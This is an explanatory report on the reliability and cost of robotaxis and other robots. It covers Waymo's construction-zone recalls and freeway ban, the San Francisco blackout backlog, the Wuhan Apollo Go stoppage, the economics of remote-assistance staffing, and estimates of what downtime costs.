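Roadworks caused a longer series of problems. Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones closing a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have either given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June as a result.

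The problem recurred in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past a police "traffic break", in which patrol cars weave across all lanes to slow the vehicles behind them. California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). The department noted that these incidents followed the corrective measures Waymo took after May.

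Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every market. It had used freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The pause was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To resume freeway rides in California, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

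Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo had already corrected the problem with police directions. The freeway problem involved 11 entries into closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from that problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

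These errors were rare. The 13 entries before the June recall happened in April and May, when Waymo probably drove more than 30 million miles in total. But only some of those miles were on freeways, and fewer still went past roadworks, so the rate per construction zone must have been much higher. An average over all miles would hide that higher rate, as well as the severity of the potential harm to people working on foot in closed lanes.

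The freeway ban would barely change an ordinary uptime figure, since the cars still carry passengers on city streets. If freeway driving is counted as a separate service, the 19 days lost in California by 30 November brought its availability for the year below 95%, even without counting the earlier halt. The interruption affected the whole fleet at once because the cars share their software.

The freeway incidents also show a weakness in counting requests for help. A remote worker can help only when a car requests it, and a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone won't request help with it. A falling rate of requests could mean that cars are handling more situations correctly, or that they are making more mistakes they don't detect. Telling the two apart requires a separate record of errors.

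In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that these situations are difficult because driving is social as well as rule-based. A driver who has never seen a traffic break will usually stay behind a police car swerving across the road with its lights on, but software may have no rule for this. Hogan expects the company to solve such cases one by one as its cars meet them. If so, each remaining case will be rarer and take longer to find, as with varied factory tasks. The recurrence in November suggests that even a known case can take more than one attempt to fix.

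### Fewer crashes, more awkward stops

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared crashes per mile in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Although they sometimes need help or leave service, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes that caused injuries.

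Companies must report many minor bumps that human drivers never would, so IIHS filtered the reports before comparing them with human crash records. It removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged which of the rest a person would typically have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles, only 22% met that standard. Waymo had 64 of these in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, or one per 780,000 miles, compared with about one per 250,000 miles for human drivers.

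| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (small sample) |

IIHS acknowledges the study's limits. The researchers had to judge which crashes people would report. Only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage, so the result can't be extended to Tesla, Zoox or other companies. With 64 crashes, the 95% range for the overall reduction is roughly 59% to 75% from chance alone. IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

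The study's mileage is less than a fifth of the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, after the study period ended, so the 68% figure is very weak evidence about freeway construction zones. It is still good evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers on the roads where they mostly drove.

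A fleet can be safer than human drivers and still stop more awkwardly, partly because it avoids many crashes by stopping. Operators design their vehicles to reach a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, when the vehicles can't continue. Motional's cars stop safely and ask for help when a situation is ambiguous, and Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway if nobody answers a request for help. A human driver would more often improvise by edging around the obstacle or following another driver's wave, which keeps traffic moving but sometimes causes a collision.

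Crash statistics also leave out most of the trouble a stopped car causes. A robotaxi that blocks an intersection for 20 minutes without hitting anything adds nothing to the crash rate, even if it delays hundreds of people or a fire engine. Requests for help are also far more common than crashes. On the one-minute assumption, Waymo would have one session every 11 to 113 miles, while the crash rate from IIHS is one per 780,000 miles. Those figures come from different years, but they imply roughly 7,000 to 70,000 sessions for every crash serious enough to report. Cars could therefore crash half as often without noticeably changing the remote staff's workload.

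People and robotaxis also fail in different patterns. Human drivers get drunk, tired or distracted at different times, so their mistakes are scattered across the city. Robotaxis don't have these problems, which probably explains much of their better crash record. But cars with the same software tend to respond to the same obstacle in the same way, so if one stops at a confusing junction, the next may stop behind it.

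An operator can make its cars stop less often by letting them proceed with less certainty. They would then need less help and block fewer roads, but they would crash more and make more undetected mistakes. Better perception and planning can reduce both the stops and the mistakes. Until then, a low rate of requests for help is reassuring only if the operator also publishes how often its cars went where they shouldn't have.

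## How many vehicles can one remote worker support, and when does that fail?

Remote assistance saves labour only if each worker can look after many vehicles. The number one person can support at a time, called fan-out, depends on how often the vehicles need help, how long each request takes, and whether the requests come at different times. In December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's cars requested help within a few hours because of a power cut in San Francisco, and many waited in the road for a response. In March 2026, about 100 robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China.

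### Calculating fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) uses two times to estimate how many machines one person can support. Neglect time is how long a machine works properly without attention, and interaction time is how long a person takes to get it working again.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot that works alone for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 30/1 + 1, or 31. While the worker helps one robot, the other 30 keep running. After the worker spends a minute on each of the others, the first robot needs help again.

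This result is an upper limit because it assumes that requests for help never overlap. Real requests arrive at random, so three robots may stop at once after a period when none did. The table uses a standard queueing model in which the same robots stop independently and help takes one minute on average.

| Robots per worker | Share of time the worker is busy | Average wait before help starts | Availability of each robot |
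|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 23 seconds | 95.6% |
| 20 | 62% | 76 seconds | 93.0% |
| 31 | 89% | 4 minutes | 85.8% |

When one worker supports 31 robots, each robot waits an average of four minutes for a minute of help, and its availability is 85.8%, compared with 96.8% if help were immediate. The number of machines one worker can support therefore depends on how long each can acceptably wait. A warehouse robot can stand in an empty aisle for a few minutes without much harm, but a car stopped in the middle of a junction needs help sooner.

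Sharing workers between machines reduces waiting. Waymo's agents return to a common pool after each answer, as the company explained in its letter to Senator Markey. Suppose twenty agents each take a minute per request, so they can clear 1,200 requests an hour. If 900 requests arrive at random each hour, the agents are busy 75% of the time and the average wait is only about two seconds. At 1,140 requests an hour, the average wait rises to 45 seconds.

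Waymo has about 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This staffing ratio doesn't measure how many vehicles one agent can support, because some vehicles are parked or charging at any time and the agents may have capacity to spare.

Better software raises fan-out, but often by less than the fall in requests suggests. A robot might make two requests an hour, one that takes a worker 10 seconds and one that takes 110. Eliminating the shorter request would halve the number of requests but raise fan-out only from 31 to about 34, because the longer request takes most of the worker's time.

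### When requests arrive together

A shared pool of remote workers works well only while one car's need for help doesn't make another's more likely. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at the same moment. Adding cities and cars to the pool smooths out random variation in requests, but it doesn't protect against an event that affects many of the cars together.

Suppose requests to the same twenty agents jump to 1,800 an hour. The agents still clear 1,200, so the backlog grows by ten requests a minute.

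| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 550 | about 27 minutes |

Demand is only 50% above capacity, but after four minutes a new request has to wait two minutes. If the car can't move without an answer, that wait meets California's definition of a stoppage event, in which a driverless car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help.

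The delay also continues after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 900 per hour after 55 minutes, the agents can clear only 300 waiting requests per hour, so the backlog takes another 1 hour 50 minutes to clear.

A real queue would probably grow more slowly after a while, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. But stopped cars make a surge worse by getting in the way of other cars, which then need help too. Confusing scenes can also take longer to assess. If each answer took 90 seconds instead of 60, the twenty agents could clear only 800 requests an hour, fewer than the 900 they handled easily before.

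A company makes this problem worse if it cuts staff as its software improves. If all 31 robots in the first example stop at once, the last one waits 30 minutes for the worker to reach it. Robots that ordinarily need help only once every five hours, a tenth as often, have a fan-out of 301. If one worker looks after 301 of them and they all stop at once, the last one waits five hours, ten times as long.

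An operator can guard against a surge by keeping spare remote workers, reducing the number of requests, or taking cars off the road before the queue grows. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its remote workers' workload in real time and, if they are overstretched, will bring in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis gives up some uptime to keep help available for the remaining cars.

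### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. The fullest accounts of what happened to Waymo's cars are two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. The city's transport agency (SFMTA) and the city's police, fire and emergency-management departments filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) two weeks later.

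Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. Most crossings went well. According to a Waymo blog post quoted by Stanford CIS, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

The table combines times from the two filings.

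| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars detect the first dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
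| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and is then blocked by a Waymo car |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area for at least part of the time and recorded 1,593 stoppage events, nearly two per vehicle. In more than 96% of these events, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, up to 64, someone had to retrieve the car.

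The 96% figure shows how rarely Waymo had to send a person, which matters for cost. It includes cars that needed remote help, since a car that waited ten minutes for a remote agent's answer and then drove away counts as having continued on its own. The figure therefore doesn't show how long the cars stood in the road.

Waymo objects to treating all 1,593 events as obstructions. It says that some did not happen at dark traffic lights, and that the total may include cars waiting at a congested merge, behind a stopped vehicle or because of other drivers' erratic behaviour. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. The company also argues that nobody can be certain whether a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop.

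These are fair reasons not to count every event as a blocked road, but only Waymo and the commission have the details needed to tell how many were. Waymo disclosed the total voluntarily and keeps the length and location of each stop confidential. The stops add up to 53 vehicle-hours if each lasted the two-minute minimum, or about 266 if they averaged ten minutes.

The city's records, by contrast, undercount incidents. They list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but SFMTA says staff left many problems unrecorded because they were busy with the emergency. Waymo's information was incomplete too. It knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city found at least four such incidents. The number of stops that caused real trouble was probably well above 42 and well below 1,593.

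The filings also differ on when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable issues at dark signals in the first hours of the blackout. That may be true of the signals, but firefighters were already moving one of its cars at 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers were calling the hotline two hours before the surge.

### When the emergency line is also busy

Waymo runs a hotline for police, fire and ambulance crews who need a car moved. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., city dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers also received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

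Slow responses to stopped cars can delay emergency and public transport vehicles. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance's route, staff called the hotline at 5:28 p.m. and called again at 5:55 p.m. to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The filing doesn't include the patient's outcome. A stopped Waymo car also delayed one of the city's public transport vehicles for 41 minutes.

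According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said that the surge in requests had delayed both its remote agents and its hotline. Common-cause failures like this make backups less useful. The hotline handles cases that remote assistance hasn't solved, so calls to it rise when the agents are overloaded.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take the cars off the road. Lurie had also intervened on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after he sent a text. The June case suggests that the hotline was a weak point even without a city-wide blackout.

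The city received most of its reports after Waymo suspended its service. Stopping new rides doesn't clear the streets, because each car still has to drive to a parking place or a depot, in this case past more dark traffic lights. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each request separately might help a car that has no room to move while the car in front of it is still waiting for help.

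Waymo's service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off. The company has since added an alert that warns staff when the cars' requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. Staff can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

The second change addresses the main cause of the backlog. In the invented example, cutting the surge from 1,800 requests an hour to 900 would prevent a queue, while handling all 1,800 would take at least ten more agents. But the change applies only to blackouts. After the fireworks in July 2026, Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again, that time because of traffic and apparently flat batteries. The city is more worried about a large earthquake, which could cut power, damage roads and overload phone networks on the same day.

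### The Wuhan stoppage

Apollo Go is Baidu's robotaxi service, and Wuhan was its largest area of fully driverless operation in China. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars had stopped with their hazard lights flashing on main roads and elevated expressways, some in the fast lane (TechNode, 2026).

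The outage affected at least 100 cars, according to a traffic police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). 凤凰网's later article, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), put the number at 80 to 100 and reported that several drivers had run into the back of stopped vehicles. Police reported no injuries.

Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). A man surnamed Lu told City News Service that his robotaxi had stopped in the middle of the Third Ring Road, with lorries speeding past on both sides, and that his calls from the back-seat screen cut off automatically (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). One passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (凤凰网, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026).

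Other passengers reached support more easily. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a passenger who saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After waiting ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, and got out. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but GDN Online reported that some hesitated to step into heavy traffic.

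Police said their preliminary finding was a "system failure" and that they were still investigating. 凤凰网 reported more specifically in July that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their programmed response of stopping in place. The passenger quoted by FintecDaily also remembered the agent mentioning a network fault.

That account is plausible because it explains why so many cars stopped together and why remote staff couldn't simply restart them. However, the article doesn't say where the information came from. Baidu had still not published the cause or its remedy by early September, so the reported loss of connection remains unconfirmed.

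If the press account is right, the cars in Wuhan lost their connection to remote agents, so adding agents could not have helped. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars could reach their agents but had to queue for them. When the connection fails, safety depends on what the car does without it. Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. A car that stops in an expressway lane has also reached a minimal risk condition in the narrow sense that it is no longer moving, but its passenger may still be at high risk.

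When remote help is unavailable, crews have to travel to each car. If ten crews each needed 20 minutes per car, including the drive through the traffic jam, they would take 3 hours 20 minutes to reach 100 cars, and passengers would wait nearly two hours on average. A company that plans its field crews for scattered breakdowns, perhaps a few a day, has no reason to keep ten on duty.

Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan the next day. By 3 August passengers could again book rides in three districts, 凤凰网 reported. Users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car, and the service at first avoided the busy city centre. The stoppage also affected other companies, because China issued no new robotaxi permits from April until an industry-wide review ended, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported.

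A car that stood in the road for two hours and then stayed out of service for the four-month suspension (124 days) lost about 1,500 times as much operating time to the suspension as to the original stop. Waymo, by contrast, was running again within about a day of the San Francisco blackout. For a fleet, repair time therefore includes finding the cause and satisfying the authorities, which can take much longer than restarting the cars.

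### Delay on the line

Remote help also travels over a network, which adds a delay called latency. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. May Mobility reports 100 to 140 milliseconds, and Nuro says its total delay is a few hundred milliseconds.

A car moving at 25 miles an hour travels 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds. A delay that long would matter a great deal to someone steering the car remotely, because the picture on their screen would always be out of date. It matters much less for remote assistance, because the car controls its own movement and can wait if a cyclist appears after the agent has suggested a route. The car is also often stationary when it requests help.

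Markey had asked for worst-case latency as well as the average. Waymo gave medians, which don't show the worst case. Tesla gave no latency figure. Its workers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, and at that speed a car would travel about 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds. Tesla says it checks the connection quality before allowing remote driving.

When remote workers give advice, waiting for a person usually matters more than network delay. Waymo's agents answer within a few seconds, and most of that time must go on reading the scene and replying. In a surge, the queue causes nearly all of the delay. A 27-minute wait is more than 6,000 times as long as a 250-millisecond network delay, so moving the agents closer to the cars would make no noticeable difference.

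### A wrong answer

A fast reply can still be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, described such a case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. State law requires drivers in both directions to stop.

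An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan replied "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The car had operated correctly until it received the answer. Waymo's safeguard against unsafe advice did not prevent this mistake, because the agent did not propose a route that the car could check for obstacles. The car requested help because its own assessment was uncertain, and it had no better information for rejecting the answer.

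Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four before the agent replied and one behind the Waymo car. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have seen other cars drive past and concluded that the bus was not signalling, but the report doesn't describe what the agent could see.

Austin's school district documented 19 school-bus violations by Waymo's cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo said it had finished updating its software by mid-November 2025, but most of the known incidents happened after that. In November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator began examining whether the update had worked. It is looking at cars that slow down or stop for a bus and then pass it, as one did on 12 January. It has not said how many of those cars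 had received advice from a remote agent.

Wrong answers also complicate fan-out calculations. A company can raise the number of cars per agent by encouraging quicker replies, and its reported waiting times would improve even if the answers got worse. Waymo says it measures correctness and handling time, and that it immediately takes agents who make a mistake off live work until they are retrained. The company hasn't published an error rate.

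### Watching and answering

Staff can support autonomous vehicles in two ways. Some monitor a vehicle constantly and have to notice when something goes wrong, as the employees who ride in some of Tesla's robotaxis do. Others, such as Waymo's and Tesla's remote agents, answer when a vehicle sends a request and are free the rest of the time.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people to do the rest and monitor the machine. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Monitoring therefore gets harder as the machine becomes more reliable, because there is less to see.

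Keeping people's eyes on the road doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a car on a test track. The car drove itself almost perfectly for about 30 minutes, then failed to avoid a stationary vehicle or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' attention on the road, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits, but 21 of them (28%) still hit the obstacle while looking at it. Those who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with it, as it had dealt with everything else.

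Constant monitoring also limits how many vehicles one worker can support. If one Waymo agent tried to watch 43 cars in turn, each car would get about 1.4 seconds of attention a minute. A worker who has to prevent crashes can realistically watch one car, or perhaps a few slow ones, which eliminates most of the labour saving.

Answering on request avoids this difficulty because each request directs the agent's attention to the right car at the right time. It is the only arrangement that lets one person support dozens of vehicles. It fails when a car doesn't recognise a problem and so sends no request, as with Waymo's cars in the closed freeway lanes.

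Remote workers can also make mistakes when events are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed about 30%. The searchers got used to answering "no" and gave up looking sooner.

Remote agents may face the same problem if cars often ask for confirmation when nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions about whether a school bus has its signals on, and only ten of the buses do. An agent who misses three of those ten and gets everything else right is correct 99.7% of the time, but those three mistakes could lead to a child being hit. We don't know whether this happened in Austin, because nobody outside Waymo knows how often its cars ask that question or how often the right answer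 is "yes". A company could test for the problem by adding recorded scenes, for which it already knows the answers, to the agents' work.

Companies try to limit fatigue among remote workers. May Mobility's agents get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, as well as lunch. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the system passes their work to someone else. Interiano writes that Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts and have to leave their desks during breaks. None of the companies published evidence that its arrangements keep error rates low late in a shift.

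Breaks also reduce the number of people available. May Mobility's agents actively work for 6 hours 55 minutes of an 8-hour-15-minute shift, or 84% of it. Keeping twenty desks occupied on that schedule takes about 24 people. Waymo lets tired agents log out, so a long surge could leave fewer people to handle a growing queue.

Bainbridge also warned that people lose skills they seldom use. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice at stepping in. Waymo retrains its agents every six months and uses simulations of recorded events. On an ordinary shift, agents get plenty of practice at answering short, routine questions but almost none at deciding which of several hundred waiting cars to help first in a city-wide blackout.

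## What do downtime and human help cost?

Unreliable machines cost money in six main ways:

- repairs, including parts, technicians and scheduled maintenance
- lost output, both from the machine itself and from others that depend on it
- spare machines, which stand idle until another one fails
- standby staff, who draw wages while they wait for something to go wrong
- accidents and recalls, including insurance, fines and suspended service
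- costs to other people, such as drivers stuck behind a stopped robotaxi

Operators rarely pay for the time that other people lose, so published figures for cost per hour or per mile leave it out.

### An invented example

Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and lasts five years. If it ran nonstop, it would work 43,800 hours and cost $2.28 an hour. If only 60% of those hours are productive, the cost rises to $3.81 per productive hour. Maintenance at $10,000 a year adds $1.90. If the robot also needs four three-minute interventions in each productive hour, from a worker who costs $30 an hour, that adds 12 minutes of labour, or $6.00. The total is about $11.70 per productive hour, roughly five times the original $2.28.

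Human help is the largest cost, and halving the number of interventions would save $3.00 an hour. Halving the robot's price or raising its productive hours from 60% to 90% would each save $1.90. Halving the maintenance bill would save $0.95. The forecasts by Todd and by Seba and colleagues leave out the cost of human help.

| Three-minute interventions | Cost of help per productive hour | Total per productive hour |
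|---|---|---|
| Four an hour | $6.00 | $11.71 |
| One an hour | $1.50 | $7.21 |
| One every 8 hours | $0.19 | $5.90 |
| One every 100 hours | $0.02 | $5.72 |

On this calculation, most of the saving comes from the first improvements in reliability. Once the robot needs help only once an hour, its price matters more than the cost of interventions, and further improvements save little.

The calculation includes wages only for the minutes a worker spends helping. If the worker spends half the time waiting, the same help costs $12.00 an hour and the total rises to $17.71. An owner with one robot and an attendant beside it around the clock would pay $50 in wages per productive hour, even if the robot rarely stopped. Reliability therefore saves the most money when it lets the owner do without the attendant or share one among many robots.

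Rare interventions can also be expensive. A technician who charges $75 an hour and spends two hours on a call-out once a week adds about $1.49 to the cost of each productive hour, as much as a three-minute intervention every hour.

The cost also depends on the robot's speed. If the robot works half as fast as a person, it needs two hours to do an hour of human work, which costs about $23, still less than the $30 a worker costs. At a third of human speed, the same work would cost $35, more than the worker.

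### What an hour of downtime costs a factory

In the example, a stopped robot loses only its own output, but in a factory it may stop a whole production line. The most widely quoted estimates of that cost come from Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024), which puts an hour of unplanned downtime at $2.3 million in a large car plant and $36,000 in a plant that makes fast-moving consumer goods.

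Siemens based its report on 181 online interviews with maintenance, engineering and IT staff at large companies in four sectors, between April 2019 and March 2023. It extrapolated from these interviews to estimate that the world's 500 largest companies lose $1.4 trillion a year to downtime, or 11% of their revenue. Siemens sells software that predicts machine failures, so it benefits if customers believe downtime is expensive.

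Siemens' method probably overstates the cost of downtime. It lists both lost revenue and the wages of idle staff, but the lost revenue would have paid those wages, so adding the two counts the wages twice. A stopped plant also uses fewer materials and may make up some of the lost production later. A plant that makes 60 cars an hour worth $38,000 each has revenue of about $2.3 million an hour, so Siemens' figure for car plants is close to the full sale value of the cars not made.

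The progress the report describes is also uncertain. According to Siemens, the average plant cut its unplanned downtime from 39 hours a month in 2019 to 27. Over the same period, stoppages fell from 42 a month to 25, but the average recovery time rose from 49 minutes to 81. Multiplying stoppages by recovery time gives about 34 hours a month in both cases, which suggests no improvement. This calculation may be inexact, because plants with many stoppages may recover faster than plants with few. But ISA's *World’s Largest Manufacturers Lose $1 Trillion/Year to Machine Failure* reports that an earlier edition of the survey found 323 lost hours a year at 72 companies, almost the same as the 326 in the 2024 report.

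Siemens' explanation for the longer recoveries is plausible. Better monitoring prevents the simple faults, so those that remain are harder to find and fix. Factories also lost skilled maintenance staff after the pandemic, and spare parts took longer to arrive. Because each recovery takes longer, costs don't fall in proportion to the number of failures.

Other suppliers' surveys give very different figures. *ABB Survey Reveals Unplanned Downtime Costs $125,000 per Hour* covers a survey commissioned in 2023 by ABB, which sells motors, drives and robots. ABB's *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour* describes a newer one. Copia Automation (2025), which sells software for managing the code that runs factory machines, found a wide gap between senior executives' estimates and plant managers' estimates.

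| Survey | Respondents | Estimated cost of one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, 2019–2023 | 181 | $36,000 to $2.3 million, depending on the industry |
| ABB, 2023 | 3,215 | About $125,000 for a typical business |
| ABB, newer survey | 3,600 | $10,000 to $500,000, according to 76% of respondents |
| Copia Automation, 2025 | 200 | $4.29 million, according to senior executives |

The surveys cover different industries and sizes of plant, and their cost figures are respondents' estimates rather than accountants' measurements. Their figures for how often factories stop also differ, probably because respondents were counting different things. In ABB's newer survey, 14% of respondents reported stoppages every week. In a survey for the toolmaker Fluke, summarised in Maintworld's *What Unplanned Downtime Really Costs*, 48% of companies reported six to ten a week.

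Reliamag's *The Real Cost of Unplanned Downtime in Manufacturing (2026 Data)* traces another common figure, $260,000 an hour, to a 2016 study of business IT systems, not factories.

Lost output is a large cost for robots that work in series, even at the lowest of Siemens' figures, $36,000 an hour. In the earlier example of a 20-robot line, one of the arms fails about every 3,000 hours and takes 8 hours to repair, so each failure costs $288,000. Spread over the running time of all 20 robots, that is $4.80 per robot-hour, twice the invented robot's purchase cost per hour. At $2.3 million an hour, the figure for a whole car plant, it would be $307 per robot-hour, although one stopped line rarely stops the whole plant.

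The same arithmetic shows when a spare is worth buying. A $100,000 spare robot that lasts five years costs $20,000 a year, so if downtime costs $36,000 an hour, the spare pays for itself by preventing 34 minutes of downtime a year. Tools, floor space and fixtures would raise that threshold. A warehouse robot that works alone may not justify a spare, since its owner loses only a few dollars' worth of work for each hour it is down.

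### Robotaxi costs per mile

Waymo doesn't publish its operating cost per mile, so outside estimates have to fill the gap. An unsigned one on the website Live in the Future puts the running cost of a Waymo car at $0.64 a mile:

| Item | Cost per mile |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | $0.20 |
| Maintenance | $0.17 |
| Insurance | $0.17 |
| Remote operations | $0.06 |
| Electricity | $0.04 |

This is weak evidence, and the list omits cleaning, depots and the crews who collect stuck cars. Waymo's cars carry a passenger for only about 55% of their miles in California, so $0.64 a mile would be about $1.16 per paid mile.

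Waymo's staffing figures provide a check on the cost of remote operations. In February 2026 it had 70 agents on duty, each supporting on average about 340 miles and 34 rides an hour. If an agent costs $30 an hour, remote help comes to about 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents a ride. That is 13% of the running cost if the other items in the estimate are right. The true figure may be lower, because Waymo employs some agents in the Philippines. Senator Markey's office objects to the use of overseas agents, partly because a substantial share of Waymo's remote workers don't hold a US driving licence.

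The cost of human help depends heavily on the number of cars per worker. Human Progress (2026) reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles on the road, though they have since relaxed the rule. The table uses assumed values of $30 an hour for every worker and 20 miles an hour for average speed.

| Staffing | Labour cost per mile |
|---|---|
| One person in every car | $1.50 |
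| One remote worker for every three cars on the road | $0.50 |
| Waymo's remote staffing in February 2026 | $0.09 |

Remote staffing at Waymo's level therefore eliminates about 94% of the cost of a driver, while a safety monitor eliminates none of it. Live in the Future estimates that a monitor adds $0.46 a mile to the cost of a Tesla robotaxi, enough to make it more expensive to run than a Waymo car. That estimate looks too low because it divides one $40,000 salary by 87,600 miles a year. Driving that far at 20 miles an hour takes 4,380 hours, more than two full-time jobs, so the monitors would cost about $1.00 a mile.

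Field staff may cost more than remote staff, but Waymo hasn't said how many field staff it employs. If it had one cleaner, mechanic or recovery worker on duty for every 15 cars, at the same $30 an hour, field staff would add about 25 cents a mile, nearly three times the estimate for remote help. Some of this work, such as cleaning, would be necessary even if the cars never failed.

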